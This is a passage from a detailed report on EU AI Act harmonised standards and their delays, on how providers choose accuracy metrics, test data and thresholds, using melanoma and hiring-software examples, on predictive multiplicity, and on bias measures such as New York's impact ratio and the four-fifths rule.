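| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness, part 3: human oversight | 14 | Public enquiry, open in Germany until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Trustworthiness, part 4: accuracy | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

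Older material on the trustworthiness framework can mislead readers because the part numbers have changed. The framework originally had two parts. A project page from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still puts logging, transparency and human oversight together in part 1, and an older DIN page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, puts accuracy and robustness in part 2. Logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy now each have their own part. Robustness has no title of its own on the July list from Portail Qualité, although the Commission asked for specifications on it.

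For providers of biometric systems, the option of internal control depends on harmonised standards or common specifications. Because neither is available for most of the requirements, a provider completing its assessment today would need a notified body. The hiring-software company can use internal control either way, but the gaps leave it without the presumption of conformity for most of its duties.

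### What a standard settles and what it leaves open

EN 18286 applies to providers in every sector, and the published scopes of the transparency and accuracy drafts are equally general. Standards this general, like the Act itself, can hardly set one acceptable error rate for every use. The European Commission accepted this in its request, which requires any standard that cannot deal with each intended purpose to at least cover a range of technical options for providers to assess and choose from.

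Such a standard can settle the procedure. Article 17 requires written procedures for matters including testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents, and the request says the quality management standard must cover everything in that article. At the hiring-software company, this could mean a document stating who must approve an acceptance threshold and when, how often the test is repeated, and where the reasons are kept. An auditor could then discover that an engineer had raised the limit from 5% to 8% after seeing the results, but would probably find nothing in the standard to show that even 5% was too high.

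The request's provisions on accuracy are similar. The standard must require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, and to measure them reliably, considering the risks to people. It must supply metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". So a provider can expect instructions on how to justify its choice of metrics, and perhaps a list of metrics to choose from, but probably not a minimum score.

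JTC 21 is also working on narrower documents, including prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems. Its international counterpart, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, has a project on evaluating systems that process language. Because each of these documents covers a single type of task, it can describe how to run a test in much more detail. Thresholds are still hard to set, because object-detection software might count cars in a car park or look for tumours, and missing one object in twenty has very different consequences in the two cases.

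Two items on the Commission's checklist are also in tension. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, yet it should avoid interpreting the law. Removing all choice from "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires interpreting "appropriate". The easiest way for a committee to satisfy both items is to specify a process in which someone picks a metric, writes down why, and has a named person approve it. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems they found. The drafters may have been avoiding hard choices, though the newness of the topic could also explain the problem.

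Process requirements are useful because they stop a provider from secretly adjusting the pass mark, but they are risky when combined with the presumption of conformity. Suppose the accuracy standard requires only a documented, risk-based choice of threshold, and its Annex Z lists all of Article 15(1) as covered. A company that carefully documented a lax threshold would be presumed to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and an authority would have to prove otherwise. The coverage listed in Annex Z therefore matters as much as what the clauses require. If it included only the duty to choose and declare metrics, the presumption would not extend to whether the level of accuracy is appropriate.

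### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute

A vendor may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard describes how an organisation should set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and improve over time. To certify a company, an auditor examines how it manages AI, but does not establish whether its products meet Articles 9 to 15.

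That limit alone would not rule it out for Article 17, which also concerns how the provider organises its work. The European Commission considered using it for that article but decided against it because the two texts have different purposes and define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity, mainly harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

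The difference affects what goes on the company's risk list. Under the ISO definition, a late product launch, a lost customer and a lawsuit from a rejected applicant all qualify. But if the software wrongly rejects suitable applicants who never find out and never sue, the company's objectives may not suffer. Under the AI Act, the provider has to look for those rejections. Organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are also meant to consider effects on individuals and society, so a careful company would probably find the problem under either text, but finding it is the main aim only under the AI Act.

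The work that goes into a certificate can still be useful. The contents list of the draft of EN 18286, published by DIN, lists one annex comparing the draft with ISO/IEC 42001 and another comparing it with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A company can use these annexes to see which existing procedures it can keep. More generally, M/613 allows European standards to build on international ones if their definitions and aims are compatible with the Act.

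### How the standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC were already reporting significant delays in September 2024. M/613 gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and they missed that deadline in all ten areas. For example, according to CEN's catalogue entry, the logging draft was due to enter public enquiry in February 2025 but did so in May 2026.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would receive those drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version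 of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

People in the working groups lost real influence, because sending final comments on someone else's text gives them less say than writing it. The members best placed to join a small, intensive drafting group are those whose employers pay for their time. The treatment of enquiry comments is harder to defend. A disability organisation might point out a serious flaw in the oversight standard, see the standard published unchanged, and watch providers rely on it until a second edition appears. CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns in advance. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and pointed out that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

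Even this shortened procedure has not produced the standards on time. The German enquiry on human oversight, for example, closed only in October 2026. Meanwhile, legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they cited the late standards and delays at national level among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

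EN 18286, the one completed case, provides a basis for estimating whether the extra time is enough. It took about eight months from the start of its enquiry to approval, and the Commission took another three to cite it. At that pace, the logging standard would reach the Official Journal around the end of April 2027 and the human oversight standard around July, less than five months before the duties apply to Annex III systems. These dates could move earlier if a formal vote is skipped, or later if the Commission's review is critical. Any draft that entered its enquiry after the end of 2026 would probably miss the December 2027 date. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will presumably have to extend it.

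### Who gets to decide

Technical standards for AI contain value judgments. If a bias standard required providers to compare error rates between men and women but made every other comparison optional, its drafters would have decided that differences by age or disability matter less. Elected legislators could make that decision openly, but in JTC 21, experts appointed by national standards bodies would make it. Citing the standard in the Official Journal would then give their decision legal effect.

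Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

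Outsiders cannot easily find out who the experts work for. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations, officials said they held no such documents.

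This makes it hard to settle whether industry dominates JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies have too much weight there. The Commission, citing a March 2025 questionnaire, says civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee. The questionnaire results are on the same closed platform. That combined category is also broad enough that it could include both a trade union official and an independent consultant with corporate clients. And a headcount is a poor measure of influence, which depends on who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. Neither claim is well supported by public evidence, and publishing affiliations would be an easy way to test both.

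The Commission defends industry's role in writing the standards primarily on grounds of expertise. It argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how companies build and test these systems, and many of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so the standards have to be workable for them. The four organisations that EU law recognises for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment also follow the committee, and the EU funds their standards work in general. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers the committees' current work for outsiders. The Commission nonetheless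 concedes that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Consensus is another safeguard, because a committee that needs broad agreement cannot simply adopt one company's wishes. But the fast-track decision weakened this safeguard for the six most delayed drafts. A small group writes those drafts, and there may be no final vote on them.

Defenders also stress that nobody has to use a harmonised standard, since a provider may show compliance in some other way. In practice this option is less useful than it sounds, because a provider that takes it carries the burden of proof, and one that sells biometric systems also loses the option of assessing itself. The standards are not voluntary in any useful sense for the people these systems are used to judge, since a rejected applicant, for example, has no say in whether the vendor follows them.

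The strongest safeguard is probably the Commission's review. Officials sent drafts back with criticism in their February 2025 exercise, and their refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 shows that they don't approve everything they receive. But they check whether a standard matches the law and the request, and the Commission says they have no power to interfere with technical content beyond that, so a value choice that fits within the law's loose wording could pass the review unchanged.

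The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, at first thought the Commission's answers incomplete. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that its review before approval was meaningful. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, which her office put in the headline of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards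 for AI* (2026). Her decision does not settle whether private committees should be making these choices, which is a question for legislators.

Access to the texts is a related complaint. Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling documents, and DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. Ten standards at that price would cost a provider about €1,050, which is little compared with the cost of complying with them. The price is a bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant, or a small charity helping one, who wants to know what the vendor should have done. After *Public.Resource.Org*, the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so people should now be able to request EN 18286 from it. But the Commission applies this only from the day of citation, and it holds that disclosing drafts, minutes and experts' contributions would harm the commercial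 interests of CEN and CENELEC. Free access by this route therefore begins only after the chance to influence the first edition has passed.

### The fallback in Article 41

If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications as binding implementing acts. The grounds for doing so include late delivery of a standard and a standard that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Providers who follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity. Those who don't must justify that their own solutions are at least equivalent, which makes common specifications harder to ignore than a harmonised standard.

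In February 2026 the European Commission said it had no plans to use this power for the AI Act. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish, might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Political responsibility would be clearer if the Commission wrote the specifications, but its caution is understandable because officials would need much of the same technical knowledge that the committee brings together, and they would be starting late.

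The Commission would also have to decide how specific to make common specifications. An official writing one for every high-risk system would know no better than JTC 21 what share of suitable applicants hiring software may reject. Common specifications would do more than the planned standards only if the Commission wrote each one for a single use, worked on it with the people affected, such as recruiters and applicants, and was willing to take responsibility for a numerical limit.

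## Setting the metric, test data and threshold for accuracy

Because the accuracy standard is still in draft, providers have to work out for themselves what Article 15(1) requires of their systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the acceptance threshold. Each choice is partly technical, but it also determines which errors matter most and who bears them. The paper's example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Accuracy is easier to check here than in hiring, because a biopsy can show whether the software was right, and no such test exists for a rejected applicant.

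### What the law means by accuracy

Engineers usually define accuracy as the share of correct predictions. In its standardisation request, the Commission defined it more broadly as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and warned readers not to confuse it with statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) connects this with two definitions in Article 3 of the Act. Performance is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. The same melanoma software could therefore be accurate enough to help a family doctor decide whom to refer, but not to replace a dermatologist.

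### Choosing the metrics

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. That figure may mean little. Suppose, in an invented example used throughout this section, that 100,000 people use an app and 200 of them have melanoma. A program that answers "no melanoma" for everyone is right 99,800 times, so it is 99.8% accurate even though it finds no cancer. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* (2025) recommends comparing a system with a trivial program like this one, but never as the only comparison.

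Suppose model A finds 95% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, while model B finds 70% of melanomas and correctly clears 99% of healthy people. In the formulas below, TP is the number of melanomas found, FN the number of melanomas missed, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number of healthy people cleared.

| Measure | Formula | Always "no" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
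| Melanomas missed | FN | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | FP | 0 | 9,980 | 998 |
| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 1.9% | 12.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
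| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 3.7% | 20.9% |

Statistical accuracy ranks the useless program first and Model A last. Balanced accuracy ranks Model A first, and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, ranks Model B first. All three metrics are standard, so a provider could justify choosing either model by citing one that favours it.

Another popular metric, AUROC, is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy mole. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, the score above which the software raises an alarm. Models A and B could be the same model with two different cut-offs. They would then have the same AUROC, so nobody could use it to choose between them.

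This weakens one of AESIA's examples. In its guide, AESIA rightly tells providers to base their metrics on the system's intended purpose and identified risks. It then applies this advice to software that flags false complaints, where the main risk is flagging a genuine one, and selects AUROC as one of the metrics. But the number of people whose genuine complaints are flagged as false depends on the cut-off, so the provider would also have to report the share of genuine complaints flagged at the cut-off it uses.

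### Weighing missed cancers against false alarms

Choosing between Models A and B requires a view on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to raise a false alarm. Let U be that ratio, so that U = 50 means one missed melanoma does as much harm as 50 false alarms. The total harm, counted in false alarms, is

harm = U × FN + FP

which comes to 10U + 9,980 for Model A and 60U + 998 for Model B. Model A does less harm only if 50U exceeds 8,982, so one missed melanoma has to outweigh about 180 false alarms. At the other end, if U is below about 7, answering "no" to everyone does less harm than either model.

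A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually means a few weeks of worry and an unnecessary appointment. A value above 180 is therefore easy to justify for a single patient, but harder to justify for a health service where 9,980 extra appointments would delay treatment for people with cancer.

The break-even value also depends on who uses the software. If p is the share of users with melanoma, it is

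U = (1 − p)(specificity of B − specificity of A) / (p × (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B)).

With p at 0.2%, this gives 180. In a clinic for high-risk patients where 5% have melanoma, it gives about 7, assuming each model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Almost anyone would choose Model A there. This is one reason the law ties accuracy to the intended purpose.

Some providers build the weighing into a combined metric. The general F-score has a parameter, β, that increases the weight on sensitivity:

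Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Engineers who want to favour sensitivity often set β to 2. Here Model B still scores far higher, at 36% against 9%, and Model A overtakes it only when β reaches about 11. Few doctors reading "β = 2" in a test report would realise that this choice puts the model that misses 60 cancers ahead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that because the effect of β is not linear, outsiders struggle to work out the value judgement behind it.

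They also raise the objection that U puts a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale, which many ethicists dispute can be done. This is a fair reason not to treat U as a fact, but a provider cannot avoid the problem by leaving U out. If the company ships Model B to the general public, it acts as though U were below 180, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately shows both kinds of error, but the company still has to weigh them against each other when it sets the thresholds. If it requires at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both models fail, and someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

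### Finding test data that resemble real use

Test data have to resemble real use and be new to the software. AESIA advises providers not to use test data to train the model or tune its settings. In its complaints example, the provider computes a digital fingerprint of each complaint to check that none appears in two data sets. These fingerprints match only when the texts are identical, so the check would miss two accounts of the same incident in different words.

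Photographs pose a similar problem. If the training data include three photographs of a patient's back and the test data include two more, the software may do well partly because it has learned what that patient's skin looks like. Splitting the data by patient avoids this but makes it harder to keep other properties, such as the type of camera, in the same proportions in each set.

Stratified sampling, the usual way to build a test set, aims to keep proportions equal. It works well for one or two properties, but most data sets are too small to stratify by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together, so developers often get each proportion right separately. The test set can then contain the right proportions of women and of Black patients but hardly any Black women.

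### How many cases are enough

Melanoma is so rare that even a large test set may contain too few cases. Suppose the company wants to show that sensitivity is above 90%, and the software finds every melanoma in the test. If its true sensitivity were only 90%, it would find all of n melanomas with probability 0.9ⁿ. To claim more than 90% with 95% confidence, the company needs that probability to be no higher than 5%:

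0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

It therefore needs 29 melanoma cases with no misses, or 46 with one miss. A random sample from the invented population would have to include about 14,500 people to yield 29 cases on average.

Twenty-nine melanomas is the minimum, but a good model would usually fail a test that small. Model A, whose true sensitivity is 95%, would find all 29 only about 23% of the time. With 200 melanomas, the company can allow up to 12 misses and still claim sensitivity above 90% with the same confidence. Model A would then pass about four times in five.

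Many developers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping instead. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies. The method is convenient but fails when the software makes no errors. If the software found all 29 melanomas in the original set, it will also find every melanoma in each redrawn set, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero.

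Any group for which the provider wants to state a result needs its own sample. Suppose 10 of the 200 melanomas are in people with dark skin. If Model A misses 6 of those 10 and 4 of the other 190, its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but for people with dark skin it is 40%. Even a perfect 10 out of 10 would only support a claim of more than about 74% for that group. Adding the other 190 cases to the calculation doesn't help, because that assumes the software works equally well for everyone, which is what the company is trying to find out. (How to compare groups once the data exist is a matter for the fairness metrics discussed under discrimination.)

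In practice, the company can solve this by deliberately looking for more cases, for example in hospital archives. It can measure sensitivity on confirmed melanomas and specificity on healthy people, then combine the two using the real share of melanomas among its users. However, archives have their own bias, because they contain melanomas that doctors found, which may be easier to spot than the ones doctors missed.

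### Benchmarks under Article 15(2)

If every vendor of melanoma software used the same well-built test set, testing would be cheaper and products would be easier to compare. Article 15(2) gives the Commission the task of encouraging such benchmarks. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page lists metrology authorities, which are responsible for reliable measurement, among the Commission's partners and mentions EU law on measuring instruments as a precedent. The article sets no deadline, and the wording "encourage, as appropriate" leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

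Little seems to have come of it. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks, and the Commission's other work on evaluation has other purposes. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six studies by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, including one on safety benchmarks, but they concern general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help providers decide whether a system is high-risk but don't help them decide whether it is accurate enough. The 2026 amendment from the European Parliament and Council left Article 15(2) unchanged, but it provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could cover accuracy in more detail.

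The comparison with measuring instruments also has limits. Everyone agrees on what a kilogram is, and a biopsy gives melanoma software a fairly close equivalent, but hiring software has no reference applicant whom every employer considers suitable. Article 15(2) covers only "the technical aspects" of measurement, so someone else would still have to set the value of U, even with an excellent benchmark.

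### Justifying the threshold

Providers commonly start by comparing the software with the people who do the job now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year and family doctors refer anyone else with a suspicious mole. Software that replaces the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only assists the family doctors. They add that some critics would hold software to a higher standard than people, partly because patients find software hard to contest.

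The comparison is less simple than it sounds. The company has to decide whether to measure against the average dermatologist or the best. And if dermatologists reach 85% sensitivity and 92% specificity, Model A finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the company is back to weighing errors. (The break-even value of U is now about 100.)

For the hiring software, the comparison is circular if recruiters' decisions define who is suitable, because the recruiters then automatically score 100%. The company would need a second panel to judge the same applications without seeing the first panel's decisions. A 5% limit for the software would look strict if the second panel turned away 12% of the applicants the first would have interviewed, and lax if it turned away 2%. Comparing the panels would not reveal prejudices they share.

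The state of the art is a second yardstick, with a firmer legal basis. Frohnapfel and colleagues trace it to Article 8(1) and Recital 74, under which the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. AESIA wants providers to compare their system with reference models of the same type, using the same test data. If a competitor's product finds 95% of melanomas at 99% specificity, the maker of Model B will struggle to defend finding only 70%. But even the best product on the market may be too dangerous to use. The state of the art also advances, so a threshold that was acceptable at launch can be too low two years later.

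Setting the threshold by expected harm addresses danger directly. The expected number of missed melanomas is the number of users × p × (1 − sensitivity). If the company accepts no more than 10 missed melanomas per 100,000 users, sensitivity has to be at least 95%. For the hiring software, a 5% limit means that 1,000 of every 20,000 suitable applicants lose their chance. This approach fits Article 9(5), which requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and for an entirely new procedure it may be the only basis available. Its weakness is that someone still has to choose the acceptable number of missed melanomas, preferably someone who would have to explain it to patients.

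Sector rules can help where they exist. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that legislators rejected a separate regime for medical devices, so most melanoma software will count as high-risk. It will have to meet both the AI Act and the medical device rules from August 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't set a minimum sensitivity for melanoma software. It mainly adds an established procedure and, for most such products, an outside reviewer. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and some of the Act's duties may no longer apply in those cases.

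EU regulators do set numerical requirements when a use is narrow enough. For HIV blood tests, the common specifications in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107 set minimum results and the number of samples to test. Regulators could probably set similar requirements for melanoma software, because the disease and the way to confirm it are well defined.

The company should decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the score itself or to the lower end of its confidence range. Finding 27 of 30 melanomas gives a sensitivity of 90%, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as low as 76%. Article 9(8) requires "probabilistic thresholds" without defining them. Applying the threshold to the lower end is a sensible reading, and it stops a company from passing a weak model by testing it on very few cases.

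### What the provider must write down

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain. The points most relevant to accuracy are below, with possible entries for the company that chose Model A.

| Point | Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Key design choices with their rationale, and decisions on trade-offs | We chose Model A because we consider one missed melanoma worse than 180 false alarms; names of the doctors consulted |
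| 2(g) | Test procedures, main characteristics of the data, metrics, and test reports with dates and signatures | 200 melanomas confirmed by biopsy, data split by patient, signed report |
| 3 | Overall expected accuracy, accuracy for specific persons or groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Sensitivity and specificity overall and by skin tone, with the number of cases behind each |
| 4 | Why the metrics are appropriate for this system | Statistical accuracy would reward software that finds nothing |
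| 5 | The risk management system under Article 9 | Why 10 missed melanomas per 100,000 users is acceptable |

Point 4 requires providers to justify their metrics, but no point explicitly requires them to justify the threshold. Point 5 covers that justification indirectly, because Article 9 contains the duties on thresholds and remaining risk. A provider could easily describe its risk process at length without explaining the threshold, so it would be wise to record that explanation separately.

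Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the instructions for use that customers receive must include the declared accuracy levels and metrics, any known circumstances that could affect them, and, "when appropriate", results for specific persons or groups. They need not explain how the provider weighed one error against another. A hospital with two dermatologists might weigh false alarms differently from the provider, so a provider that wants its product used safely should explain its reasoning to customers.

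### When equally accurate models disagree

A model can perform well for every group and still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. Suppose the hiring company trains its software 200 times, each time on a slightly different sample of past applications, and gets 200 models with similar accuracy. The models agree on most applicants, but for one applicant, 120 recommend rejection and 80 recommend an interview, so her outcome depends on which model the company happened to deploy. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

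Frohnapfel and colleagues propose two ways to measure it. They take the most accurate model and collect every model whose accuracy is within a margin ε of it. This collection, R, is the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A person's conflict ratio is

c = min(n₀, n₁) / |R|

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of models that give each answer and |R| is the number of models in the set. The applicant's conflict ratio is 80 / 200 = 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. The second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ.

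Nobody can list every possible model of a complex type, so Frohnapfel and colleagues tested a shortcut, training a modest number of models with varied settings and data. On artificial data in which half the cases had random outcomes, 10,000 models trained on identical data largely failed to reveal the conflicting predictions, while 200 models trained on resampled data revealed most of them. They also used COMPAS, a US data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A complete search found over two million comparable decision trees, and 52% of people received a different prediction from at least one of them. With only 500 models trained in the ordinary way, the share was 48%. The check takes little compute for small models like these, but few companies could afford to retrain a large language model hundreds of times.

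The amount of conflict depends heavily on ε. Frohnapfel and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points in the artificial experiment and in another on US employment data. The best employment model was about 78% accurate, so the set could include models that were 68% accurate. Most buyers wouldn't call a 68% model and a 78% model equally good, and a narrower margin could well show less conflict. Agreement between models doesn't prove they are correct, since 200 models trained on the same prejudiced decisions may all reject the same suitable applicant.

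Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on the words "specific persons" in Annex IV and Article 13, which they read as requiring information about individuals. A court could just as well take the phrase to mean kinds of people, especially as a provider can't know in advance whom deployers will assess. They recognize this difficulty and propose that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new person, and that humans examine the contested cases more closely. They acknowledge that this would require more of deployers than the Act currently does.

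The tool would be useful even if the legal reading fails. The hiring company already has a recruiter review a sample of rejections every week. She could start with the rejections that have the highest conflict ratios, where a second opinion is most likely to change the outcome. She could still check some others at random to catch mistakes on which all the models agree.

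## Measuring discrimination

Software that rejects 5% of suitable applicants overall may reject 3% of the suitable men and 8% of the suitable women. Discrimination law concerns that gap, and legislators have taken two approaches to measuring it. New York City specifies the figure that employers must publish, while the EU requires providers to look for bias but lets them decide how to measure it.

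### A law that names its metric

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the figure that the independent auditor has to calculate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category:

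impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75.

Under the city's 2023 rules, auditors must also report ratios for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

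Neither the law nor the rules set a pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, has met its audit duty and can keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the ratio in a discrimination claim. Most people compare the ratio with 0.80, a figure from a much older federal document.

### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, without intending to discriminate. Under this principle, called disparate-impact liability, a test that screens out far more Black than white applicants is unlawful unless it relates to the job. Enforcement agencies then needed a way to decide which differences were large enough to pursue. In 1978, four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted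 the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978).

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* calls the 80% threshold a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcers' attention to serious discrepancies. The agencies did not intend it as a legal definition of discrimination. A ratio below 0.80 moves a case to its next stage, where the employer has to show that the selection method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective method with less impact.

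The rule's standing is now weak. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that the Guidelines were still in effect but unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its detailed criticism concerns the studies employers must carry out to justify a test with adverse impact. One type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The office did not single out the 80% figure, and it still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

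The opinion does not bind courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says employers can still face disparate-impact claims. But the federal personnel office removed its references to the Guidelines, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's rules define the impact ratio themselves, so the city's audits should continue if the Guidelines are rescinded, but auditors may lose the federal benchmark that gave 0.80 its meaning.

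### What a ratio of 0.75 leaves out

Some of the difference in the example could be due to chance. With 350 applicants, a 95% confidence range for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the ratio when selection rates are equal. Selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the range narrows to 0.68 to 0.82.

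The EEOC deliberately didn't make statistical significance the main test, because a small sample often fails to confirm even a large real difference. It makes an exception for very small numbers. In one of its examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, which also gives a ratio of 0.75. If one hire had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact. In the example with 350 applicants, nine selections would have to change to reverse the difference. An enforcer applying the Guidelines would probably ask the employer to explain that difference, even though it narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level.

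The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. If 100 of the men and 56 of the women were suitable, and the tool selected only suitable people, it selected about 80% of the suitable people in each group. That may be a good answer to the claim of discrimination, provided the judgement of who was suitable wasn't biased.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If the company rewrites its advertisement so that 40 of the women it would have rejected never apply, it selects 45 of 110 women, or 41%. The ratio rises to 1.02, although no more women get interviews. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

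Separate ratios for sex and race can hide differences between subgroups defined by both, such as Black women and white women. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, as do white and Black applicants, so both ratios are 1.00. But the ratio for Black women compared with white women is 0.60. The EEOC thought such cases unlikely and did not require subgroup comparisons. New York's rules are better because they do require them, though they cover neither age nor disability.

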